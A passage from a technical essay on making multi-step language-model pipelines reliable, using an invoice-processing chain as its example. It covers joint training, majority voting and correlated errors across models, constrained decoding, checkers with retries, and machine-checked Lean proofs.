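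Developers can also optimise prompts and weights together. In 2024, Dilara Soylu, Christopher Potts and Omar Khattab searched for better prompts, ran the chain with them, finetuned the model on the steps of the runs that gave good final results, and then searched for prompts again. Averaged over their models and tasks, the best combinations beat finetuning alone by up to 60% and prompt optimisation alone by up to 6%, so most of the benefit over finetuning could have come from better prompts.

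Both methods give every step in a successful run the same credit, including wrong steps that did no harm. Wang and colleagues assigned credit more precisely with a tree of runs. Applied to the invoice chain, their method might take two readings of the same invoice and continue each one four times. If the first reading leads to three correct ledger entries and the second to one, the first gets a reward of 0.75 and the second 0.25. Training makes the first reading more likely and the second less likely. The program then compares matches that followed the same reading, so the matching component isn't penalized for a bad reading.

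Reinforcement learning works only if some runs succeed. In the company simulation, it raised the average score from 83.5 to 84.9 when the model had first learned from a teacher's examples. Without those examples, the score was 61.1.

Joint training can also make components depend on each other in ways nobody planned. Suppose the extraction component always drops the last three zeros of German totals, and the matching component learns to put them back. The ledger entries are right, so the training rewards both components. The shortened total is still a valid number, so it passes a type check. But if the firm later replaces the extraction component with one that reads €48,000 correctly, the matching component may turn it into €48 million.

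The firm would then lose much of what it wanted from a chain. It could no longer test the extraction component on its own, because the output that works best in the chain would differ from what the invoice says. It also could not replace one component without retesting, and perhaps retraining, the others. In Yang and colleagues' system, an engineer can still change a tool and its translator without changing the planner.

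A firm that can label enough intermediate outputs to train on has good reason to train its components separately, then retrain them on the inputs they receive in the running chain. If it can't, it can still limit the damage from joint training by labelling a few hundred by hand and rejecting any new version of a component that does worse on them, even if the final results improve.

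## Can repeated sampling and voting correct the errors that remain?

If a component's errors vary from one attempt to the next, a program can remove almost all of them by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. In the best demonstration so far, a small general model used with voting made more than a million moves in a row without a mistake. Voting does not help when the answers tend to be wrong in the same way. On many inputs, even language models built by different companies tend to give the same wrong answer.

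In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can be reliable even if its parts sometimes fail, as long as they fail independently and not too often. His designs ran several copies of each part and took a majority vote. If three copies are each wrong independently with probability e, at least two are wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, so an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%. Von Neumann had to build the vote counters from unreliable parts too, which limited the reliability of the final output. In a chain of language-model components, ordinary code can count the votes, so the main worry is whether the errors are independent.

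### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles that models had failed in "The Illusion of Thinking". With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Their system, MAKER, makes each move as follows:

1. The program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs.
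2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. Each remaining reply is a vote for its combination of move and position. The program collects votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. The program sends the winning move and position to the next call.

To see how much this helps, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have w + k right ones. A particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The second sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the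 first, whatever the value of w. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of a wrong and a right result. Those two chances add up to 1, which gives

probability that the vote is right = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

The chance that all s steps are right is this number raised to the power s. The table shows the result for p = 0.998, which means one wrong reply in 500.

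| Lead required (k) | Error rate per step after voting | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 500, so a chain 500 times longer needs a lead of only one more vote. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, which is just over three in this case, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s log s. Voting would also help a much shorter chain. With a 99% accurate component and a lead of two, a 100-step chain would succeed 99% of the time instead of 37%, using about two calls per step.

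The compute needed grows much faster if each call makes several moves. Two replies agree only if all their moves match, and a reply with m moves is entirely right with probability p^m. The wrong replies scatter over many different answers, so most of them are wasted votes. The compute per move therefore rises exponentially with m, roughly as 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.998, it is about 1.2 times as high with 100 moves per call as with one, about 7 times as high with 1,000, and about 500 million times as high with 10,000. These figures assume that a model is as accurate per move in a long reply as in a short one, but Zhao's experiments on longer lists suggest that it would be less accurate.

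### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rates and prices of several models on a sample of single moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small general model from OpenAI, and gave it no extra training for the puzzle. A reasoning model, o3-mini, made fewer errors but would have cost more. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, they needed a lead of three votes. Their formula gives the same lead for any error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36% per reply.

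The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It decided most steps within the first few votes, but one step took 18 rounds. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model mistook disc 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disc. It then moved disc 13 onto that peg. The wrong replies recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted them as separate answers and split the votes for the wrong move.

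Discarding long or badly formatted replies also helped. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. With long replies kept and badly formatted ones repaired, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding both kinds of reply made these double errors less common.

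Before the full run, the researchers tested 10,000 sampled steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. By the rule of three, the model could still get up to 0.03% of steps wrong both times, or about 300 in the full run. The perfect full run is much stronger evidence, and suggests that the model's most common answer is wrong on fewer than about one in 350,000 steps of this kind.

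The researchers gave the model a complete strategy in advance: move the smallest disc one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move with another disc. They also divided the task into single moves, and they could check agreement exactly, since two replies match if they contain the same numbers. They acknowledged that a short program could solve the puzzle, and said they wanted to test how reliably models carry out a known plan. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, GPT-4.1 mini also decided how to split up the task. With enough voting, it solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

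Many components lack an exact test of whether two outputs agree. The extraction component has one, because code can convert 48.000,00 and 48,000.00 to the same number before counting the votes. But two good letters to a supplier will almost never match word for word, so a person or another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong.

### Inputs that the model usually gets wrong

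Voting makes errors more likely when p is below one half. If each sample has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving a single wrong one, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right result to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for ordinary majority voting with any number of possible answers. It shows that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance of choosing the right one shrinks exponentially as samples are added.

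Average accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much voting will help. The two extraction components described at the start each read 99% of invoices correctly. For the one with scattered errors, requiring a two-vote lead cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.01%. The other always misreads the same supplier's layout, so its error rate stays at 1% however many times the program samples it.

Even rare errors of the second kind make long chains unreliable. Suppose the model's most common answer is wrong on one step in 10,000 and voting corrects every other error. A 10,000-step chain then succeeds with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, however many votes each step gets. A 100-step chain would still succeed 99% of the time.

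Repeated sampling may also add little for a finetuned component that gives a short answer without reasoning. Voting finds the model's most common answer, which a program can usually get in one call by always taking the highest-scoring token. When Mohsenvand compressed an arithmetic model, one correct answer scored 8.9 logits below a wrong one, so at the standard temperature it would appear at most about once in 7,000 samples. Voting is more useful when the model writes out its reasoning first, because different lines of reasoning can lead to different errors.

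Voting has produced much smaller gains on harder tasks than on the Tower of Hanoi. In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested self-consistency, sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer. It raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school arithmetic from 83.6% to 86.4%. If every problem had been equally hard and the errors independent, a majority vote among just three answers would have scored 93%. On 30 competition problems, the score fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a difference of only four problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, voting lowered the expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems it studied. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its words reliably identified the problems where voting would help.

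The same wrong answer can also win the vote repeatedly. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned which software tools to use and in what order. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in an independent run on 24 of 25 tasks. Changing how the model generated plans still produced the same wrong winner on 14 of 15 tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, however, only 5 of 22 wrong winners recurred when the method changed, so varying how the model approaches a task may prevent some shared errors.

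Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Althoubi also tested methods that give more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after statistical correction.

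### Different models, similar mistakes

A developer could instead ask several models, hoping they fail on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. For k voters with average correlation r, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent voters as

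k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

The result for this panel is 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of the 51 items may be matters of opinion, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

Two other studies tested panels on more practical questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three models decided whether events that people had bet on, such as an election result, had happened. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, perhaps partly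 because all three read the same search results.

| Task | Number of models | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Whether an event happened (Kota) | 3 | 83.4% | 82.4% |

A panel can do worse than its best member because weaker models outvote that member. Comparing the two is slightly unfair to voting, since a developer doesn't know in advance which model will be best. But a developer with a labelled test set can identify that model and pay for one call instead of nine.

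Letting the models discuss their answers can make them even less independent. In Kota's study, debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, below that of any single model, because models with right answers switched to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65% of them to models reinforcing each other's false assumptions.

Unanimous agreement also does not ensure a correct answer. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kota's three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions and were right on 97.9% of those. Such agreement could be a sensible way to decide which questions to send to a person, but the remaining 2.1% error rate is about 40 times what a 100-step chain allows.

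A unanimous verdict can be less trustworthy than majority verdicts are overall. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates error rates for nine voters who each err 20% of the time, except in a tenth of cases, where misleading evidence seen by all of them raises that rate to 90%. The majority is wrong in 11.75% of all cases and in 24.28% of unanimous ones, because the voters are more likely to agree unanimously when they have all seen the misleading evidence.

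### The error floor

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the error that remains with an unlimited number of voters. In their model, each voter's answer depends on two random influences, one common to all voters and one its own. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from the common influence. With enough voters, the separate influences average out, and the majority is wrong whenever the common influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right with probability p, the remaining error is

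Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves the same limit. This error floor is above zero for any positive correlation. The table shows it for voters that are each 99% accurate, together with the success rate of a 100-step chain whose steps fail independently.

| Latent correlation between voters | Error that remains with unlimited votes | Success over 100 steps |
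|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.13% | 87% |
| 0.84 | 0.56% | 57% |
| 1 | 1% | 37% |

Li and Hai estimated these correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The latent correlation between open models from different families averaged about 0.6. Between repeated samples from the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, so taking the majority vote of three samples barely reduced errors.

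These figures seem to conflict with MAKER's perfect run, which also relied on repeated samples from one model. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. GPT-4.1 mini had a complete rule for the next move and occasionally made mistakes applying it, whereas a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in nearly every sample. A developer should therefore measure how correlated the errors are on the component's own task, by checking how often a second sample is wrong when the first one is.

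Using models from different families reduces shared errors only somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs of models judging whether statements were true, mostly by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one reading method, mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

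Their formula for two voters suggests that diversity could matter more for components that are already accurate. If two voters have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

e² + r × e(1 − e).

At an error rate of 1%, the first term is only 0.01%, and nearly all shared errors come from the second term. Cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 would then reduce the shared error rate by more than a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%. That is a useful gain, but the rate would still be about five times the limit for a 100-step chain.

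Pairwise correlations can also fail to show when a whole panel gets the same question wrong. Suppose three models answer the same four questions, each gets two wrong, and every pair shares exactly one wrong question. All three could miss one question, and each could miss a different one of the others alone. Or each pair could miss a different question together, with no question missed by all three. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

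Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) therefore measured directly how often all the models in a pool fail on the same question. No method that chooses among the models' answers can get such a question right. Sixty-seven models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations had implied a rate of about 2.3%. Because there were only 17 such problems, the margin of error is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and faulty answer keys could account for some of them, as Vendrow and colleagues found on other benchmarks. But the result suggests that floors calculated from correlations, including those in the table above, may be too low.

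### When a right answer loses the vote

Chen's limit applies only when no model has the right answer. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that at least one model had answered correctly.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tried to recover correct answers that the majority had outvoted. Their system finds where the models' reasoning diverges and asks another model, the auditor, which branch has better support. On school arithmetic problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time. Where the majority was right, it kept the right answer 97.3% of the time.

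The auditor is worth using only if the majority is wrong fairly often. It spoils 2.7% of the results the vote gets right, so it does more harm than good unless there are at least 4 cases it could rescue for every 100 the vote already gets right. It would make a component that is 99.9% accurate after voting less accurate. The auditor also cannot help when no voter found the right answer. For those cases, the developer needs better components or information from outside the panel.

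### Voters trained on the same synthetic data

Finetuning every component on synthetic data, as proposed, creates another source of shared errors. Voters trained on one teacher's labels would all learn its consistent mistakes, and the majority answer would repeat them. The voters would also share any weakness caused by a gap in the data, such as the missing credit notes.

Suppose each voter makes scattered errors on 0.2% of invoices, and all voters repeat the teacher's mistakes on another 0.05%. A 100-step chain with one call per step succeeds 78% of the time. Taking the majority of three voters at each step removes nearly all the scattered errors and raises this to 95%, but adding more voters barely helps because the remaining errors are nearly all shared. Finetuning voters on one dataset would be expected to make them more accurate but also to increase the share of their remaining errors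 that they have in common.

No published experiment appears to compare voters trained on the same synthetic data with voters trained on separately generated data. The nearest result comes from *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (2026), an entry in a competition to classify psychological defence mechanisms in conversation. The paper finetuned five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on different portions of one augmented dataset, with any two copies sharing three-quarters of their training data. Voting raised the F1 score from 0.315 to 0.373, so the copies did not make all the same mistakes. But models that score this low make many scattered errors that voting can remove, so the result is weak evidence of how much voting would help models that are already 99% accurate.

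*Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that training data from a shared source does not necessarily make models fail on the same examples. Its system combines a large model with a small one trained partly on the large model's synthetic data, and both look for false statements in descriptions of images. To generate data, the large model writes a description and inserts an error, which is a different task from finding errors in a description it did not write. The argument is weaker when the model generating the data labels it by doing the same task as the voters, because its mistakes then become errors in the labels.

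A developer could try to make the voters less likely to share errors by using different teachers, invoice generators and base models, or by giving one voter the text of an invoice and another the image. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that finetuning on synthetic data from several sources can preserve more variety in a model's writing than data from a single source, but it did not test whether the resulting models make different errors.

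The invoice firm could run the missing experiment. It would train one pair of voters on the same synthetic invoices, and each voter in a second pair on invoices from a different teacher and generator. It would then test both pairs on 5,000 real invoices with carefully checked labels. If each voter had a 1% error rate and the errors were independent, a pair would fail together on an average of 0.5 invoices. If the first pair failed together on ten invoices and the second on one, that would be good evidence that the shared training data caused the extra failures.

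## When can a checker or ordinary code supply the missing reliability?

Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the voters share, so removing the last errors requires a method that doesn't make the same mistakes. A developer can restrict what the component can write, check each output and retry when the check fails, or replace the model with ordinary code for that step. Restricting the output prevents badly formed answers but not wrong values. An exact check catches every error it covers, and in 2026 exact checking let teams of fallible agents write correct proofs millions of lines long. Most office work allows only partial checks, so a person has to handle some cases.

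### Restricting the output

Programs usually expect a component's answer in a fixed format. A common one is JSON, which lists named fields and their values between curly brackets. A schema describes which fields must appear and what type of value each can hold. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing anything that breaks the schema. For a component that must return a total and a currency, it works like this:

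1. Before the first call, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can follow what.
2. At the start of the answer, the grammar allows only an opening bracket or a blank space. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the model picks from those.
4. It repeats this after every token. Once the model has written the field name "total" and a colon, only the start of a number can follow.
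5. The answer can end only after the closing bracket, when all the required fields are present.

Suppose a model is about to write a number, and it gives 60% probability to a quotation mark, 36% to the digit 4 and 4% to other digits. A quotation mark would turn the amount into text, so the software removes that option, and the probability of 4 rises to 90%. The relative odds of the digits don't change, so the restriction adds no information about which number is right.

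OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports an early measurement of what constrained decoding adds to training. A version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them in 93% of tests, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. An answer could still break off if the model refused the request or reached its length limit, and OpenAI warned that the values in a valid answer could be wrong.

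The restriction can even hide an error. Suppose the extraction component starts to copy a German total as printed, 48.000,00. Without the restriction, the output is invalid JSON and the program reports a fault. With it, the model can write 48.000 and a comma, but the comma ends the field in JSON, so the last two zeros can't follow. The program receives 48.000, a valid number, and reads it as 48 instead of 48,000.

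*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. All five matched the schema every time with constrained decoding, while four of them matched it in only 79% to 93% of the tasks without it. Constrained decoding also removed some content errors, because two models that had written a receipt's prices as text now had to write numbers. But when a request called for a web search and an email, the smallest model still only searched, since the schema accepted a single action. Another model did both, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

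Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a required format, can't improve the format of a model that already gets it right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it left the accuracy of such models' tool calls unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5 points.

The gap between valid output and correct values can be large. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions about supplied texts, with answers required in a given schema. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, produced valid output 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right. No model did better than 83.0% on ordinary text or 67.2% on text from scanned documents. The models may be better than these figures suggest, because the scoring was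 strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers switched reasoning off where they could.

Long schemas cause a different problem. In *ExtractBench* (2026), turning on the providers' constrained modes cut the number of valid outputs from 107 to 77 out of 210. A résumé schema that every provider rejected accounts for 26 of the 30 lost outputs.

A schema should also let the model report that a value is missing. If it requires an order number and the invoice doesn't show one, the model has to invent one, so the developer should allow the value "not shown". For the matching component, the schema can limit the permitted values to the firm's open orders. The component then can't return an order that doesn't exist, though it can still pick the wrong one. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) notes that Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, advises developers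 to report valid outputs, correct answers and valid but wrong answers separately. A single score for valid output would hide wrong answers like the one for the £40.80 invoice.

### Checking and trying again

Suppose a component is right with probability p on each attempt, and a perfect checker accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one. The component needs one attempt with probability p, two with probability (1 − p)p, three with probability (1 − p)²p, and so on, for an average of 1/p attempts. A weaker component therefore needs more attempts but passes on no errors.

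An imperfect checker accepts right outputs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. It therefore accepts each attempt with probability pa + (1 − p)b, and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by that. The earlier formula for filtered training labels also gives the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the table, the imperfect checker again accepts 99% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones.

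| Right on one attempt | Checker | Average attempts | Wrong among accepted outputs | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 1 | 1% | 37% |
| 99% | Imperfect | 1.02 | 0.10% | 90% |
| 99% | Perfect | 1.01 | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | Imperfect | 1.8 | 9.2% | almost 0% |
| 50% | Perfect | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | Imperfect | 5.3 | 48% | almost 0% |
| 10% | Perfect | 10 | 0% | 100% |

A 100-step chain allows each step at most one error in 1,950 outputs. To bring a 99% accurate component down to that rate, a checker must catch at least about 95% of its wrong outputs.

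The table assumes that every input has the same chance of success. But a component that always misreads one supplier's layout will never get those invoices right, and each retry gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong reading. If the checker has an independent 10% chance of accepting each wrong reading, it will accept wrong readings for 10% of that supplier's invoices after one attempt, 27% with up to three attempts, and eventually all of them with unlimited attempts. The developer should set a low limit on retries and send a person any invoices that still haven't passed.

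A check also needs information that the component's error hasn't affected. For example, code can check the extraction component's output by testing whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. But if the component reads lines of 30.000,00 and 18.000,00 as 30 and 18, and the total of 48.000,00 as 48, the check passes. Comparing the invoice with the price on the purchase order would catch the mistake, because that price comes from the firm's own records.

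### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proof is the strongest case for building on fallible components. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved.

In August 2026, dozens of agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines of Lean. It rests on 29,511 theorems. With no checker and a 0.1% chance of error in each theorem, the chance of getting them all right would have been about one in seven trillion. A 95% chance of getting them all right would have required an error rate of one in 575,000 theorems.

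The agents made mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes one that approved a lemma on the last day and then, after another agent objected, found that it was false. A false lemma can't damage the result, because the kernel won't accept a proof of it, but it does waste time. The agents reviewed each other's statements mainly to avoid that waste.

They worked through a platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which stores each theorem's statement apart from its proof. An agent can split a hard theorem into smaller statements, prove the theorem assuming they hold, and leave them for others to prove. The platform accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stored statement, so one agent's output can become another's input without either having to trust the other. People check the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestones, while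 agents add as many other lemmas as they like.

The platform had checked each proof separately, so the Anthropic team then rebuilt all of them as one project. A second program confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and a separately written kernel accepted the whole proof. A full build takes just under six hours on a 96-core machine.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the platform or a researcher directing them. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof, and a grader checked each proof they submitted.

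The largest project so far is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff and dozens of agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, used a different argument in place of a faulty one. The exact checker thus exposed errors that had stayed in print despite decades of expert reading.

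The kernel guarantees that the proof fits the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement, but they might not discover one that made the theorem easier to prove. The same post reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of a set of proved statements faithful to their intended meaning.

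Checkers can have faults too. The Lean (2026) release notes for July describe a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. A separately written kernel did not have this flaw, which is a good reason to check proofs with both.

### Filling gaps from other checks

When a component declines to answer or a check times out, the rest of the system can sometimes fill the gap. For example, if one line amount on an invoice is illegible, the system can calculate it by subtracting the other amounts from the total. If two are illegible, subtraction gives only their sum, but the system can still work out both if the purchase order shows one of them.

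*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, June 2026) shows when this kind of recovery settles a whole task. It treats the task as many linked claims, each true or false. For each claim, one agent either reports the right value or abstains. Each check covers a small group of claims and either reports a result or fails to. Agents and checks exchange information over several rounds, and a claim is settled once only one value fits that information.

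Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic error in step 3. Suppose agents approve steps 1 and 2 and abstain on the others. If a check on steps 2 and 4 passes, step 4 is right. If a check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, step 3 must be wrong, because the other two are right. A passing check shows that every claim it covers is right, but a failing check shows that a particular claim is wrong only if all the others in its group are known to be right.

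The mathematics is simplest for checks that work like the invoice total, where any one missing value follows from the rest. Suppose each claim belongs to three checks, each check covers six claims, the checks always work, and agents abstain on a share ε of claims. Let x be the probability that a claim is unsettled before a given check contributes. A check can settle a claim only if the other five in its group are settled, which has probability (1 − x)⁵. The claim stays unsettled if its agent abstained and neither of its other two checks can help, so in the next round

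x = ε[1 − (1 − x)⁵]².

The calculation starts with x equal to ε and repeats. If agents abstain on 40% of claims, x falls to zero and the system settles nearly every claim. At 45%, x stops falling before it reaches zero, and about 32% of claims stay unsettled however many rounds follow. The threshold is about 43%. Engineers use the same formula for codes that restore missing bits in a transmission, so the theory gives some support to Millidge's hope of borrowing error correction from hardware.

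The formula describes very large systems with randomly arranged checks. In a small system, a few claims can remain unresolved because every check on one of them also depends on another, as with two illegible lines on one invoice. Adding a check that covers only one of the unresolved claims can make it possible to resolve the others.

The theory assumes that every reported result is correct and that failures are independent. It suits proof kernels and exact tests, which usually fail by returning no answer. It does not cover a language model that confidently approves a wrong step. The system would then use the false value to settle other claims, so the mistake could spread.

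### Tasks without an exact check

The matching component's output can't be checked exactly when an invoice and an order describe the same goods in different words. A developer can ask a second model to judge the output, but that model may make the same mistakes as the component. The developer therefore has to measure how many wrong outputs the second model accepts before relying on retries.

Adding judges helps less than it should. In their work on DIANOIA, Yang and colleagues estimate the error left by R reviewers who each err with probability ε and whose errors have correlation ρ as

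ερ + ε^R(1 − ρ).

If three reviewers each had a 10% error rate and erred independently, all three would be wrong 0.1% of the time. That would rise to about 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. On a set of programming tasks, going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

The component can also abstain and pass the case to a person. Suppose it reads 10,000 invoices and would get 100 wrong. If it abstains on 300, including 90 of those 100, only 10 of the other 9,700 are wrong, or about 0.1%. If it abstained on 300 at random, it would catch about three errors and the rate would stay at 1%. A developer should therefore test whether the component abstains on the inputs it would otherwise get wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that models varied widely in how accurately they abstained.

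Abstentions add up along a chain as errors do. If each of 100 steps passes 3% of its cases to a person, only about 5% of runs finish without interruption. That may suit a firm that processes a few contracts a day, but not one that processes thousands of invoices.

### Why use a language model at all?

If a program can check an answer exactly, perhaps a program could also produce it, which would make the model unnecessary. This is true of arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi.

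But checking can be far easier than producing. A program that tried every possible proof in turn would in principle find one for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the search would take impossibly long. The agents needed 11 days and about six billion tokens to write a proof that a computer can now check in six hours. Similarly, code can easily confirm that an order number appears in a supplier's letter and exists in the firm's records, but it can't easily work out which of several numbers the supplier meant.

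Language models can also help with steps that belong in code. A model can write the currency conversion code once, and a programmer can test it before anyone uses it. If the code is wrong, it fails the same way every time, and a single correction fixes the error for every later invoice.

The five steps of the invoice chain can then be divided as follows:

| Step | Who does it | Check | Errors that can remain |
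|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the fields | Language model with restricted output | Each value appears on the page; the lines add up | A real value in the wrong field; a consistent misreading of the number format |
| Convert to pounds | Code | Tests before use | None if the inputs are right |
| Match to an order | Code when the order number matches exactly, otherwise a language model limited to open orders | Supplier and price agree with the order | The wrong order from the same supplier at a similar price |
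| Apply the approval rule | Code | Tests before use | None if the inputs are right |
| Write the ledger entry | Code | The entry agrees with the stored values | None if the inputs are right |

Suppose extraction and matching are each 98% accurate, and each has a check that accepts 99% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones. If the program sends every rejected case to a clerk, the clerk handles about 55 of every 1,000 invoices, and the program gets about 4 of the rest wrong. Without the checks, it would get about 40 wrong. Finetuning both components to 99.8% accuracy would cut the errors from 4 to about 0.4. Clerks would still handle about 23 invoices, mostly because the checks had rejected correct outputs.

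## Which tasks can be divided this way, and when does one general model do better?

A task divides well when each part needs only a few known inputs and someone knows how to combine the results. Splitting helps most with long, repetitive work, where a single model tends to make mistakes about which step it has reached. One general model does better on short tasks that it already gets right, on tasks whose parts all depend on the same background, and on work too rare to justify training a specialized model.

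### What a task needs

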